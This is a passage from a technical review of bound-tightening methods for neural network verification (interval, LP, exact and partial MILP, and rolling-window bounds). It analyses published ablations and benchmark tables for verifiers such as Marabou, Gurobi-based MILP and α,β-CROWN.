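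A direct test would be to run PMNR without steps 3 and 4, keeping its linear programs and slopes. Shmuel and Katz don't report such a run. They also don't report the number of unstable neurons after the root procedure or the number of nodes in the search, either of which would help show what the joint bounds add.

The best evidence for joint bounds comes from ReluBilinearSoftmax, where Marabou solved 29 queries with neurons chosen by score but only ten with neurons chosen at random, the same number as with DeepPoly or F+BC. The two PMNR configurations used the same linear programs and method of choosing slopes, so the difference must come from which neurons had joint bounds, unless the random choice was unusually unlucky. PMNR-ALL solved the remaining seven queries by adding more joint bounds, which also suggests that they help. On ReluSignMax, Marabou also solved nine fewer queries with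 random selection, but those were probably the nine that finished close to the time limit, so a modest slowdown could explain the loss.

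## Interval, LP and exact bounds ahead of a MILP solver

Much of PMNR's gain probably comes from its linear programs, but Shmuel and Katz never tested those on their own. Other researchers have studied LP bounds more directly, in verifiers that encode the whole network as a MILP and use a general solver such as Gurobi for the search. These verifiers finish computing bounds before the search starts, so the two stages are easy to time separately.

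Marabou can also compute LP and MILP bounds, so the results are relevant to it. But it uses DeepPoly by default, and none of the main experiments compared LP bounds with DeepPoly. Their baselines were interval propagation or something looser, which left more room for improvement than DeepPoly would have.

### How the encoding uses the bounds

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable ReLU with one binary variable, a. If the input x lies between l and u and the output is y, the constraints are

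y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a is 0, the third constraint forces y to be 0, and the fourth has no effect because x is never below l. If a is 1, the fourth constraint forces y to equal x, and the third has no effect because x is never above u. Fixing a therefore selects one phase, just as a case split does.

The constants l and u must be valid bounds. If u were too small, the encoding would exclude some possible outputs and could hide a counterexample. Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding correct but slow the search. Gurobi first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation from the first section. When the input is 0, this relaxation allows an output of up to 1.5 with bounds of −3 and 3, and up to 50 with bounds of −100 and 100.

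Tighter bounds can also make the problem smaller by fixing the phase of some ReLUs. A ReLU with a known phase needs no binary variable, since its output is either always 0 or always equal to its input.

LP bounds come from the relaxed encoding of the earlier layers, and exact bounds from the same encoding with its binary variables kept. The two-neuron example from the last section shows the difference. With x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], let

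z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2.5.

Each ReLU outputs at most 2, so interval propagation gives z an upper bound of 1.5. The triangle relaxations limit the sum of the two outputs to 3, so LP lowers the bound to 0.5. The true maximum of the sum is 2, so the exact upper bound is −0.5. Only the exact method shows that a ReLU with input z is always inactive.

Exact bounds can take exponentially long to compute, because each one requires a search over the phases of earlier neurons. But while a MILP solver looks for a maximum, it keeps lowering a proven upper limit on that maximum. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the verifier can stop the search at any time and use the current limit as a valid bound.

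### Removing one device at a time

Tjeng and colleagues built their verifier around three devices, and their ablation removes each in turn.

Progressive tightening begins with interval bounds and solves linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still undecided. For each neuron, it computes the upper bound first and stops if that bound is zero or less. Otherwise, it computes the lower bound and stops if that bound is zero or more. Without progressive tightening, the verifier uses linear programs from the start.

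Restricting the input domain means the bounds only have to hold for inputs the query allows, which here are images that differ only slightly from one test image. Without this restriction, the verifier computes bounds that hold for every possible image and imposes the limit on pixel changes afterwards.

Asymmetric bounds are the separate constants l and u in the encoding. Some earlier verifiers used −M and M instead, where M is the larger of −l and u.

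The test network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Gurobi's main search had a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Times are averages per image.

| Device removed | Seconds on bounds | Seconds solving | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
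| Restricted input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 105 | 3.00% |

Progressive tightening more than halved the total time without changing the average number of nodes. It loses nothing because a stable neuron's bounds no longer appear in the encoding, so they don't need to be tightened further.

The restricted input domain gives the best evidence that tighter bounds were worth computing. Finding new bounds for each image took about two seconds longer than reusing the same bounds for all images, but it saved 56 seconds of solving. The table leaves out the 3,593 seconds it took to compute the reusable bounds, which would add about 0.4 seconds per image if spread over MNIST's 10,000 test images.

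Removing asymmetric bounds slowed the search further, but most of the added time was spent computing bounds. The paper doesn't explain why. Each linear program must have taken hundreds of times longer to solve. A larger number of them can't be the main reason, because the run without progressive tightening already solved at least one for every neuron after the first layer, and all of them together took under eight seconds. If the constants −M and M also replaced the bounds of stable neurons, those neurons would have looked unstable again, and the linear programs would have been much larger.

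(At about 4,600 seconds per image, the full test set would take almost a year and a half on one machine. Tjeng and colleagues don't say whether they used many machines or fewer images for this row.)

None of these experiments switches off LP tightening. With all three devices in place, the verifier spent 98% of its time on bounds, and more than 95% of images needed no branching. Interval bounds alone might have led to a longer search but a shorter total time. The ablation supports computing bounds for the right input set and using them efficiently, but it doesn't show that LP tightening saves more time than it takes.

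### Unstable neurons on five MNIST networks

The ablation network was also unusually easy to verify. Its training minimized a provable upper bound on the worst-case error, computed from a linear program. After tightening, an average of only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. The table compares it with four other MNIST networks, all with pixel changes of up to 0.1. One, labelled SDP, was trained similarly, but with a semidefinite program, a more general optimization problem. The two labelled adversarial were trained on images altered to cause mistakes. The fourth column gives the average number of digits that the bounds alone ruled out as answers.

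| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Digits excluded | Mean nodes | Mean seconds, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, LP | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 1.91 | 3.52 |
| Large convolutional, LP | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8.18 | 46.33 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 749.55 | 135.74 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87.17 | 3.69 |
| One hidden layer, SDP | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 4,641.33 | 312.43 |

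The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long to verify. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of ReLUs.

The number of unstable neurons is still a poor predictor, on its own, of how many nodes the solver explores. The large convolutional network and the SDP network had about the same number of unstable neurons, yet Gurobi explored an average of eight nodes on the large network and more than 4,600 on the SDP network. The output bounds had already excluded most of the wrong digits on the large network but none on the SDP network, where the search had to deal with all nine.

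These experiments date from 2017, and their times depend on the solver as well as the bounds. On the ablation network, the average total time rose from 3.52 seconds with Gurobi to 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK, two open-source solvers. Tjeng and colleagues don't separate these totals into time spent on bounding and on search, so it is unclear whether a weaker solver makes tight bounds more useful or just slower to compute.

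### Naive, LP and exact bounds on 96 networks

Tjeng and colleagues limited their bounds to interval propagation and LP. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) tested whether exact bounds are worth the extra computation. They trained 96 MNIST classifiers, one for each combination of four network shapes, L1 or L2 regularization, three regularization strengths and four pruning thresholds. Regularization penalizes large weights during training, L1 by their absolute values and L2 by their squares. Pruning then set every weight below the threshold to zero.

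For each neuron, they computed LP bounds and MILP bounds with a one-hour limit per bound. If Gurobi ran out of time on a MILP, they used the bound it had proved so far, so some of the "exact" bounds may not be exact.

They also calculated "naive" bounds, which take much less computation. These give every neuron in a layer the same range, from −B to B. To find B, they add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, take the largest total, multiply it by the largest upper bound in the previous layer and add the largest bias.

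Suppose a layer has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two neurons without biases. The first has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 3 and 2. The naive method gives both neurons the range [−5, 5]. Interval propagation gives [−1, 1] for the first and [0, 5] for the second, which fixes the second as active. The naive method can never fix a phase, because its range always extends equally far on both sides of zero. The symmetric constants that Tjeng and colleagues found so slow have the same limitation. The study therefore doesn't show how well ordinary interval propagation would have worked.

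LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds. Badilla and colleagues compared the lower bounds on the last layer, where errors from earlier layers can build up the most. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons (10×100), the LP bound was twice the MILP bound. The relative difference between the two grew exponentially from layer to layer.

A factor of two between the bounds is a poor guide to the effect on the search. If the exact lower bound is −1 and the LP bound is −2, the neuron may be unstable with either bound, and its triangle relaxation grows only moderately. But when a bound is near zero, a tiny difference can determine whether the phase is fixed. Badilla and colleagues report neither the number of unstable neurons nor the number of search nodes, so readers cannot tell how often the more precise bounds fixed a phase.

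LP bounds were also much faster to compute. A 10×100 network has 1,000 hidden neurons, so exact bounds require solving 2,000 MILPs, each of which can take up to an hour.

### Which bounds helped the search

Badilla and colleagues then used the three kinds of bounds in verification. They chose one L1-regularized network of each shape and ten images, one of each digit, and let each pixel change by up to 0.18. Gurobi had one hour per query to find the change that most favoured a wrong classification. (The paper gives the pruning threshold for these networks as 0.0002, which is not one of the four thresholds listed but is one of the regularization strengths.)

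Gurobi solved the most queries to optimality with the MILP bounds, followed by LP and then naive bounds. The order was different for queries on which it came within 1% of the optimum. By that measure, LP bounds did better overall, and the results varied with the network's shape:

- On the shallower networks, Gurobi reached the 1% level with all three kinds of bounds, and naive bounds worked about as well as the others.
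- On the 2×800 network, it reached that level on more queries with LP bounds than with MILP bounds.
- On the deepest networks, MILP bounds gave the best results.

The one-hour limit did not include the time spent computing the bounds, so the experiment measures how much each kind of bound helps the verifier but not whether computing it saves time overall. This omission matters most for the deepest networks, where exact bounds helped the most but computing them required searching through the most earlier layers. Badilla and colleagues left this time out deliberately, because it matters less when many problems can share the same bounds.

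The 2×800 result is surprising because the MILP bounds took far longer to compute and still seem to have made the search slower. Tighter constants cannot weaken the triangle relaxation, but they can lead Gurobi to branch in a different order. With only ten queries per network and no repeated runs, chance could easily explain a small difference. LP and MILP also have less room to improve the bounds in a network with only two hidden layers. Because the pixels vary independently, interval propagation is exact for the first layer, so the other methods can improve on it only from the second layer onward.

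Badilla and colleagues also appear to have computed one set of bounds for each network before choosing the images. If so, the bounds had to hold for every possible image, as in the ablation where Tjeng and colleagues removed the restriction on the input domain. Bounds computed for a single image and changes to it of up to 0.18 would have been tighter, and the three methods might have ranked differently.

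The measure of success doesn't quite match verification either. To answer a robustness query, Gurobi only needs to determine whether a wrong digit can score higher than the right one. It could stop once it found a counterexample or proved that none exists, often long before it came within 1% of the optimum. The tighter bounds might help less in an experiment that stopped at that point.

Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a general rule. They also suggest using more precise methods in deeper layers, but they didn't test that combination.

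### LP tightening on 1,080 networks

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, compared LP bounds with interval bounds on a much larger set of networks. They trained each network to approximate one of three functions of two variables, then used Gurobi to minimize the network's output over the whole input range. A verification query can also take this form, but it usually has a much smaller input set and a threshold that lets the solver stop early.

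The 1,080 networks had between one and ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Their training used six levels of L1 regularization, including zero. A third of the networks used standard ReLUs, and the rest used clipped ReLUs, whose output is capped at 2 or 5. Gurobi had 300 seconds to solve each problem.

The solver solved 912 problems with LP bounds and 911 with interval bounds. Among problems solved with both, LP tightening reduced the solving time to 0.57 times the original and the average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bounds to 0.54 times the original (both geometric means). The proportion of stable neurons rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

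A speedup to 0.57 times the original time would bring a problem under the limit only if Gurobi needed between 300 and about 526 seconds without tightening. Most of the unsolved problems probably needed much longer, which would explain why the net gain was only one. Without regularization, for example, Gurobi could not find the minimum of any network with more than four layers of 50 neurons. Gurobi may also have solved some problems with interval bounds but not with tightening, which would reduce the net gain.

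In a geometric mean, halving a time of 0.1 seconds counts as much as halving a time of 200 seconds, so the mean doesn't show how much total time tightening saved.

Plate and colleagues also don't say whether the times include the linear programs. They refer to the time taken to solve the main optimization problem, which suggests that they left the linear programs out. On easy problems, tightening could take longer than it saves. A network with ten layers of 50 neurons needs about 1,000 linear programs. If each took five milliseconds, tightening would take five seconds. If it then cut the solving time to 0.57 of the original, it would save time overall only on problems that took more than about 12 seconds to solve without it.

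The linear programs could take much longer on larger networks. *DCEmbed* (2026) includes this kind of tightening as a baseline and warns that it can take a long time even with a limit of 0.1 seconds per solve. At that limit, with two solves per neuron, one pass over 1,000 neurons could take up to 200 seconds.

Plate and colleagues did not test exact bounds. They cite earlier work for their claim that the time spent on the MILPs quickly outweighs the time saved later.

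### Narrower bounds without a faster search

Plate and colleagues also tested a way of rescaling a trained network, which shows why the average width of the bounds can be misleading. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. They chose the factors to make the network's weights and biases as small as possible overall.

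The table compares rescaling with LP tightening and three levels of L1 regularization. Width and time are ratios to the unchanged baseline, so lower is better. Stable neurons are in percentage points.

| Change | Solved with change | Solved without | Total | Width ratio | Stable neurons | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP tightening | 912 | 911 | 1,080 | 0.541 | +5.5 | 0.570 |
| Rescaling | 307 | 303 | 360 | 0.388 | 0.0 | 0.936 |
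| Rescaling and LP tightening | 299 | 303 | 360 | 0.160 | +7.2 | 0.467 |
| L1 regularization, 10⁻⁷ | 287 | 151 | 360 | 0.261 | +21.3 | 0.280 |
| L1 regularization, 10⁻⁵ | 352 | 151 | 360 | 0.052 | +12.2 | 0.109 |
| L1 regularization, 10⁻³ | 349 | 151 | 360 | 0.009 | +37.9 | 0.028 |

Rescaling narrowed the bounds more than LP tightening did, but it reduced solving time by only about 6%. This makes sense because rescaling shrinks a neuron's bounds and its actual values by the same factor. If a neuron's true range is [−1, 3] and its bounds are [−2, 6], halving everything gives a range of [−0.5, 1.5] and bounds of [−1, 3], which are still twice as wide as the range. The relaxation becomes more precise only if a method narrows the bounds relative to the true range.

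The combination of rescaling and LP tightening appears faster than LP tightening alone, but the two rows cover different networks. Plate and colleagues could rescale only the 360 networks with standard ReLUs, while the first row also includes the 720 with clipped ReLUs. In the clipped networks they examined, LP tightening noticeably narrowed the bounds only in the first few layers. Rescaling cannot change the sign of a bound, so the larger gain in stable neurons probably comes from leaving out the clipped networks, which could also explain some of the additional speedup. Plate and colleagues also note that a few exceptional cases may account for much of that speedup. Gurobi solved four fewer problems with the combination than with neither rescaling nor LP tightening.

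The number of stable neurons can also be a misleading guide to solving time. The weakest regularization made more neurons stable than the 10⁻⁵ level did, yet its average solving time relative to the baseline was more than twice as high. The bounds were five times narrower at the 10⁻⁵ level. Regularization changed the networks themselves, so the narrower bounds could reflect smaller true ranges as well as smaller errors.

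### Depth and width

Depth is the main reason interval bounds become loose. Interval propagation computes the width of a neuron's interval by multiplying the width of each input by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results. If each layer triples the widths, they grow about 59,000-fold over ten layers. A ReLU can cut off the negative part of an interval, which slows this growth but often doesn't stop it.

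LP bounds grow more slowly than interval bounds because they take some of the dependencies between neurons into account. On one ten-layer network, Plate and colleagues found that LP tightening reduced the bounds in the last layer by about two orders of magnitude. The LP bounds still grew exponentially with depth, and the paper doesn't report the speedup separately for shallow and deep networks. Badilla and colleagues found that the gap between LP and exact bounds also grew exponentially from layer to layer.

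A query can also be deep because it uses the same network several times. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, study networks that control a physical system over several time steps. They argue that tightening is particularly important there because the bounds have to pass through the network and the system at every step.

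*Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of depth from that of network size by comparing networks with about the same number of parameters. The largest had around 200,000, arranged as two layers of 455 neurons, six of 199 or twenty of 102. In the twenty-layer version, the interval bounds were about 10¹⁰ wide on average. The two-layer networks had tighter bounds at every size, and Gurobi consistently solved them fastest. The task was again to minimize the network's output. The experiment used interval bounds throughout, so it doesn't show how much of the difference LP tightening could remove.

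### Regularization and weight pruning

For Plate and colleagues, regularization made far more difference than LP tightening. Gurobi solved 151 of 360 problems without regularization and 349 of 360 at the strongest level. Each set of 360 counts 180 networks twice, once with interval bounds and once with LP bounds. The networks also became less accurate at high levels of regularization, especially when approximating the most irregular of the three functions. Regularization is only an option while the network can still be trained, and verifiers are usually run on networks that can't be changed.

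Badilla and colleagues found that regularization and weight pruning also reduced the time needed to compute bounds, more so for exact bounds than for LP bounds. Exact bounds may therefore be practical on a sparse network where they would take too long on a dense one.

Lastrucci and colleagues prove that weight pruning never widens interval bounds if the remaining weights stay the same. Setting a weight to zero removes one term from the sum that determines the width, and the effect carries through to later layers. Retraining after pruning could widen the bounds again, but in the experiments they kept narrowing even though every pruned network was trained further.

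The proof applies only to interval bounds. The first example in the first section was

z = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1),

with x in [−1, 1]. Interval propagation gives z a range of [−1, 3], although z is always 1. If weight pruning removes the second term, interval propagation gives [1, 3], which is half as wide. But now z really does vary between 1 and 3. Symbolic bounds, which were exact before, have become wider. A solver that uses symbolic bounds, DeepPoly or LP might therefore gain less from weight pruning than one that uses interval bounds.

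Lastrucci and colleagues found that pruning made optimization between ten and ten thousand times faster, depending on the size of the original network. They compared removing individual weights, removing whole neurons, and removing neurons after training with a penalty designed to make some of them unnecessary. Removing 99% of the weights, 80% of the neurons, or, after training with the penalty, 60% of the neurons made the largest networks solvable within two hours.

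They attribute the speedup to smaller problems, fewer binary variables and tighter bounds, but all three changed together. On the largest twenty-layer network, using the special penalty to remove 60% of the neurons narrowed the bounds by up to ten orders of magnitude and removed 72% of the binary variables left after Gurobi's own simplifications. No run kept the original network and changed only its bounds, so we can't tell how much of the speedup came from tighter bounds.

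Tjeng and colleagues found a similar speedup in 2017 on their SDP network, which has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and enlarged the rest to keep the total size of the weights the same. With 90% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's set to zero, the average verification time fell from 312.4 to 22.2 seconds, and the proportion of images that timed out fell from 16.5% to 0.8%. The error rate on ordinary test images rose from 4.18% to 4.93%.

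Tighter bounds may not explain much of this gain. Interval bounds are already exact for a single hidden layer, and enlarging the remaining weights would have offset at least some of the tightening. Tjeng and colleagues suggest two other reasons, a smaller MILP and fewer numerical problems from very small weights. They don't report the number of unstable neurons before and after pruning, which would help show whether tighter bounds contributed.

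## Exact optimization for selected neurons or layers

In the experiments of Badilla and colleagues, exact bounds helped Gurobi most on the deepest networks, where they also take the longest to compute. Lastrucci and colleagues note that most optimization-based tightening uses LP bounds instead. Other methods keep some of the binary variables. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) uses partial MILP, which keeps binary variables for a few ReLUs and relaxes the rest. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) keeps them for every unstable ReLU but includes only a few layers at a time.

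### Partial MILP

Partial MILP works through the network layer by layer and solves two small MILPs for each neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. The MILPs use the encoding from the last section, but only K of the earlier ReLUs have binary variables. The others keep their triangle relaxations. The resulting bounds are valid but can be wider than exact ones.

In the worst case, solving one of these MILPs takes 2^K linear programs, so K has to be small. Liao and colleagues measured the effect of K on the third layer of an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, using one image. With no binary variables, the average width between a neuron's bounds was 1.76 after 2.6 seconds of computation. With 21 binary variables, the width fell to 1.13 but took 48 seconds to compute. With all 116, it fell to 0.90 but took 3,300 seconds. Using 21 variables gave almost three-quarters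 of the narrowing from using all 116, in under 2% of the time.

Tightening every layer also matters. When Liao and colleagues used LP bounds instead of partial MILP for the second layer, the bounds on the third layer were much looser. They therefore solve many small problems instead of a few larger ones for the output neurons alone.

### Choosing the ReLUs from a relaxed solution

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of partial MILP, which ranks neurons by the width of their bounds multiplied by their outgoing weight. Liao and colleagues compared this rule with two others.

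The global score comes from branching heuristics, much like the score Shmuel and Katz use to choose neurons for joint bounds. It estimates a ReLU's effect from the network's weights and the current bounds. For a bias-free ReLU in the layer just before the target neuron, the score is the outgoing weight times the largest gap between the triangle's upper line and the true ReLU, which occurs when the ReLU's input is 0.

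The solution-aware score uses the gap at the point where the relaxation actually reaches its maximum. To find an upper bound for a neuron z, the procedure is:

1. Relax every ReLU and solve one linear program for the largest value of z. The solution gives an input and an output for each earlier ReLU.
2. For each ReLU in the layer before z, subtract the correct output for that input from the output in the solution. Multiply the difference by the ReLU's weight in z. If the weight is negative, the score is zero, because the linear program has already chosen the lowest possible output, which is the correct one.
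3. For each ReLU one layer further back, replace its output with the correct one and estimate how much this changes z through the layer in between.
4. Give binary variables to the K ReLUs with the highest scores and solve the resulting MILP.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and let

z = 3 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The true maximum of z is 3, but the triangle relaxation gives 4, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. At that point the first ReLU has the correct output of 1 for its input of 1, but the second has an output of 1 for an input of 0, when it should be 0. The solution-aware scores are therefore 0 and 1, and a binary variable for the second ReLU lowers the bound to 3.

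The other two rules choose the first ReLU because its weight is larger. The global scores are 1.5 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second, and the scores under Huang and colleagues' rule are 6 and 4. But a binary variable for the first ReLU leaves the bound at 4. If the query is whether z can reach 3.5, only the solution-aware choice is enough to prove that it can't.

The global score can also be too low. Suppose a change must pass through another unstable ReLU, with bounds of −1 and 1, to reach z. The global score always counts half of the change. If that ReLU has a negative weight in z, its output in the relaxed solution lies on the true ReLU function, so the whole change may get through when its input is positive, and none when its input is well below zero. The solution-aware score accounts for which case applies.

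Liao and colleagues prove that a ReLU's solution-aware score is never smaller than the improvement from giving a binary variable to that ReLU alone. After they correct the ReLU's output and adjust the next layer, the solution satisfies all the constraints of the stricter problem with the binary variable, so the maximum of that problem can't be lower than the corrected value of z.

The proof doesn't cover ReLUs that help only in combination. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the relaxation gives a maximum of 3. Adding a binary variable for either ReLU alone leaves the maximum at 3, but adding one for each lowers it to the true value of 2. If the linear program returns the solution x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first ReLU has a score of zero, even though computing the exact bound requires a binary variable for it.

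### Variables and time needed for equal accuracy

The main comparison of the rules used CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs that classifies CIFAR-10 images. For one image, Liao and colleagues measured the average width of the bounds in the fourth layer with up to 30 binary variables per problem. The solution-aware score needed 10 variables to match the accuracy of the global score with 22, and four to match Huang and colleagues' rule with 24. On a second image, the global score needed about three times as many variables as the solution-aware score.

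The difference in time was smaller, because many of the extra ReLUs chosen by the global score were irrelevant to the bound and added little to Gurobi's work. The solution-aware score was still faster at every level of accuracy in the plot for one output neuron. The extra ReLUs also made the running time less predictable. Over the nine wrong classes for the first image, the global score used 30 binary variables and took between 47 and 113 seconds per class. The solution-aware score used 14, and its times had about half the variance. The average bounds were almost equal, and both scores ruled out the same eight classes.

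A score that works well for choosing binary variables can work poorly for deciding the order in which to branch on them. With the same 60 ReLUs, Gurobi took 306 seconds using its own branching order, 281 using the global scores, and 971 using the solution-aware scores. The solution-aware scores describe one relaxed solution, which soon becomes irrelevant as the search moves into other branches.

Limiting the number of binary variables also worked better than stopping a full MILP early. In one test on an MNIST network, partial MILP with six binary variables reached an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds. The full MILP had only reached 3.35 by then and needed 407 seconds to match it.

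### Queries decided with partial MILP

Liao and colleagues combined the solution-aware rule with α,β-CROWN in a verifier called Hybrid MILP. It first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on the two largest networks, then uses partial MILP on the images still undecided. They tested the first 100 images on each of six networks they chose for being hard to verify. Refined β-CROWN, the third verifier in the table, computes exact bounds for as many early neurons as it can and passes those bounds to a complete search. Times are averages over all the images.

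| Network | Undecided after short run | Undecided, α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Undecided, refined β-CROWN | Undecided, Hybrid MILP | Seconds, α,β-CROWN | Seconds, refined β-CROWN | Seconds, Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 57 | 50 | 13 | 13 | 1,026 | 92 | 46 |
| MNIST 5×200 | 50 | 46 | 9 | 8 | 930 | 80 | 71 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 63 | 58 | 21 | 15 | 1,163 | 102 | 61 |
| MNIST 8×200 | 56 | 54 | 16 | 8 | 1,083 | 83 | 78 |
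| MNIST 6×500 | 51 | 50 | – | 10 | 1,002 | – | 402 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 22 | 20 | – | 11 | 373 | – | 417 |

The short run left 299 images undecided across the six networks. α,β-CROWN resolved 21 of them when given 2,000 seconds per image, while partial MILP resolved 234. Those 234 were all UNSAT queries, since partial MILP can prove robustness but doesn't search for counterexamples.

The Hybrid MILP times appear to include the short run and the tightening. Because many images never reach partial MILP, the averages understate how long it takes on those that do. On CNN-B-Adv, partial MILP must have taken about half an hour for each of the 22 remaining images. The times also depend on the hardware, since partial MILP ran on 20 CPU threads and α,β-CROWN used a GPU.

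Hybrid MILP uses the bounds to decide the query directly and returns no answer if they are too loose. A complete search could then start from the tightened bounds, but Liao and colleagues didn't test that combination. They also didn't repeat the benchmark with the global score, so there is no count of how many queries each selection rule decides on each network. On CNN-B-Adv, selection by the global score might decide just as many queries but take somewhat longer.

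Marabou 2.0 verified 28 of the 100 images on MNIST 5×100 with a limit of 10,000 seconds, while Hybrid MILP verified 77. This result shows how hard these queries are for Marabou's search, but not whether partial MILP bounds would make it faster.

### Exact bounds over a window of layers

Zhao and colleagues reduce the size of each MILP by leaving out early layers. To bound a neuron in layer t with a window of H layers, they start from the known bounds on the outputs of layer t − H and encode everything from there to the neuron exactly. The window then moves forward one layer. With H = 2, the bounds for the second hidden layer account for the whole network up to that layer, but those for the third start from the first layer's output bounds, and those for the fourth start from the second layer's. The first hidden layer needs no optimization because interval propagation is already exact there.

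The window loses any dependency between the values at its starting layer. In the first section's example, z = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) with x in [−1, 1], a window that starts at the two ReLU outputs leaves out the x they share, so it gives z the same loose range as interval propagation. A window one layer longer includes x and gives the exact value.

Longer windows therefore give tighter bounds, but each problem has more binary variables and takes longer to solve. Zhao and colleagues tested this trade-off on one query, number 48 in their benchmark. A two-layer window fixed no neurons in the third and fourth hidden layers, while a three-layer window fixed almost as many as optimization over the whole network.

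They also stopped each optimization once the neuron's phase was fixed, or after 30 seconds, when they used the best bound proved so far. On query 48, the time limit hardly changed the number of fixed neurons. Without it, tightening the third and fourth layers with a window of three took more than four hours.

Huang and colleagues had used a sliding window in 2020 and also found that longer windows usually gave tighter output ranges but took more time. On their largest network, with more than 87,000 neurons, they could use a window of only two layers, and the output range narrowed by 2% to 4%. They attribute this to the short window, but they also refined only a small fraction of the neurons. They measured output ranges but did not run a complete search.

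### Window bounds in a complete search

Zhao and colleagues passed their bounds to Gurobi for a complete search, so their experiment tests more directly whether tightening is worth the time it takes. They used a VNN-COMP benchmark of 90 queries about MNIST networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, but excluded five queries because the α-CROWN code returned errors. The window covered two layers in the three-layer networks, three in the five-layer networks and five in the seven-layer networks, where these depths include the output layer.

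Each query had a total time limit of 20 minutes. Width is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input, and the last column is the sum of tightening time and search time.

| Bounds | Fixed neurons | Unstable neurons | Width | Solved, of 85 | Seconds tightening | Seconds searching | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 122 | 634 | 2,028.35 | 37 | 3.5 | 708.6 | 712.1 |
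| CROWN | 454 | 302 | 96.16 | 62 | 3.5 | 345.9 | 349.4 |
| α-CROWN | 487 | 269 | 53.52 | 61 | 4.9 | 340.7 | 345.7 |
| Whole network | 654 | 102 | 12.87 | 79 | 121.2 | 81.1 | 202.3 |
| Rolling window | 654 | 102 | 12.38 | 80 | 90.2 | 64.7 | 154.9 |

Compared with α-CROWN, the rolling window fixed 168 more neurons per query. Tightening took 85 seconds longer, but search took 276 seconds less, and Gurobi solved 19 more queries. Three of the solved queries had been difficult for leading complete verifiers, including query 48, which no verifier in the competition had solved.

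The rolling window gave slightly narrower bounds on average than the whole network. If Gurobi had solved every problem to optimality, the whole-network bounds would have been at least as narrow, because those problems include all the window's constraints and more. The larger problems hit the 30-second limit more often, which explains the difference and means that the "whole network" bounds in the table aren't necessarily exact.

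The α-CROWN result is relevant to Marabou, whose default bounds are equivalent to CROWN's. Optimizing the slopes nearly halved the average bound width and fixed 32 more neurons, but Gurobi solved one query fewer and the average total time fell by only about 1%. Much narrower bounds at the root may therefore make little difference to the number of solved queries. The gain could be larger in Marabou, which could also use α-CROWN during the search.

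Zhao and colleagues did not test LP bounds, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain required binary variables. Huang and colleagues compared LP and MILP refinement. LP was much faster and worked well on their shallowest convolutional network, but it gave looser output ranges than MILP on the two deeper ones.

Tightening with MILPs was slower on easy queries. Interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds led to more solved queries at short time limits, and the more computationally intensive methods overtook them only at longer ones. The averages in the table appear to count each timeout as 20 minutes. If so, the solved queries took an average of about 34 seconds with CROWN and 90 seconds with the rolling window.

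The tightening times also depend on a large computer. Zhao and colleagues requested 512 processor threads so that Gurobi could optimize all 256 neurons in a layer at once. If every thread were busy, 90 seconds of tightening would use almost 13 hours of processor time. With 32 threads, the same work could take up to 24 minutes, which is longer than the time limit. Many threads were probably idle, because some neurons needed little or no optimization. Even so, a user with an ordinary machine might have to choose a shorter window or a stricter limit per neuron.

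## Tightening at every node of the search

Shmuel and Katz ran their slower procedure only at the root, but tightening that runs after every split has to be much faster. A 2020 paper on the verifier nnenum tested ways to replace linear programs with bounds that take less time to compute. Clip-and-Verify, from 2025, instead reuses constraints that the verifier has already computed.

### Replacing linear programs in nnenum

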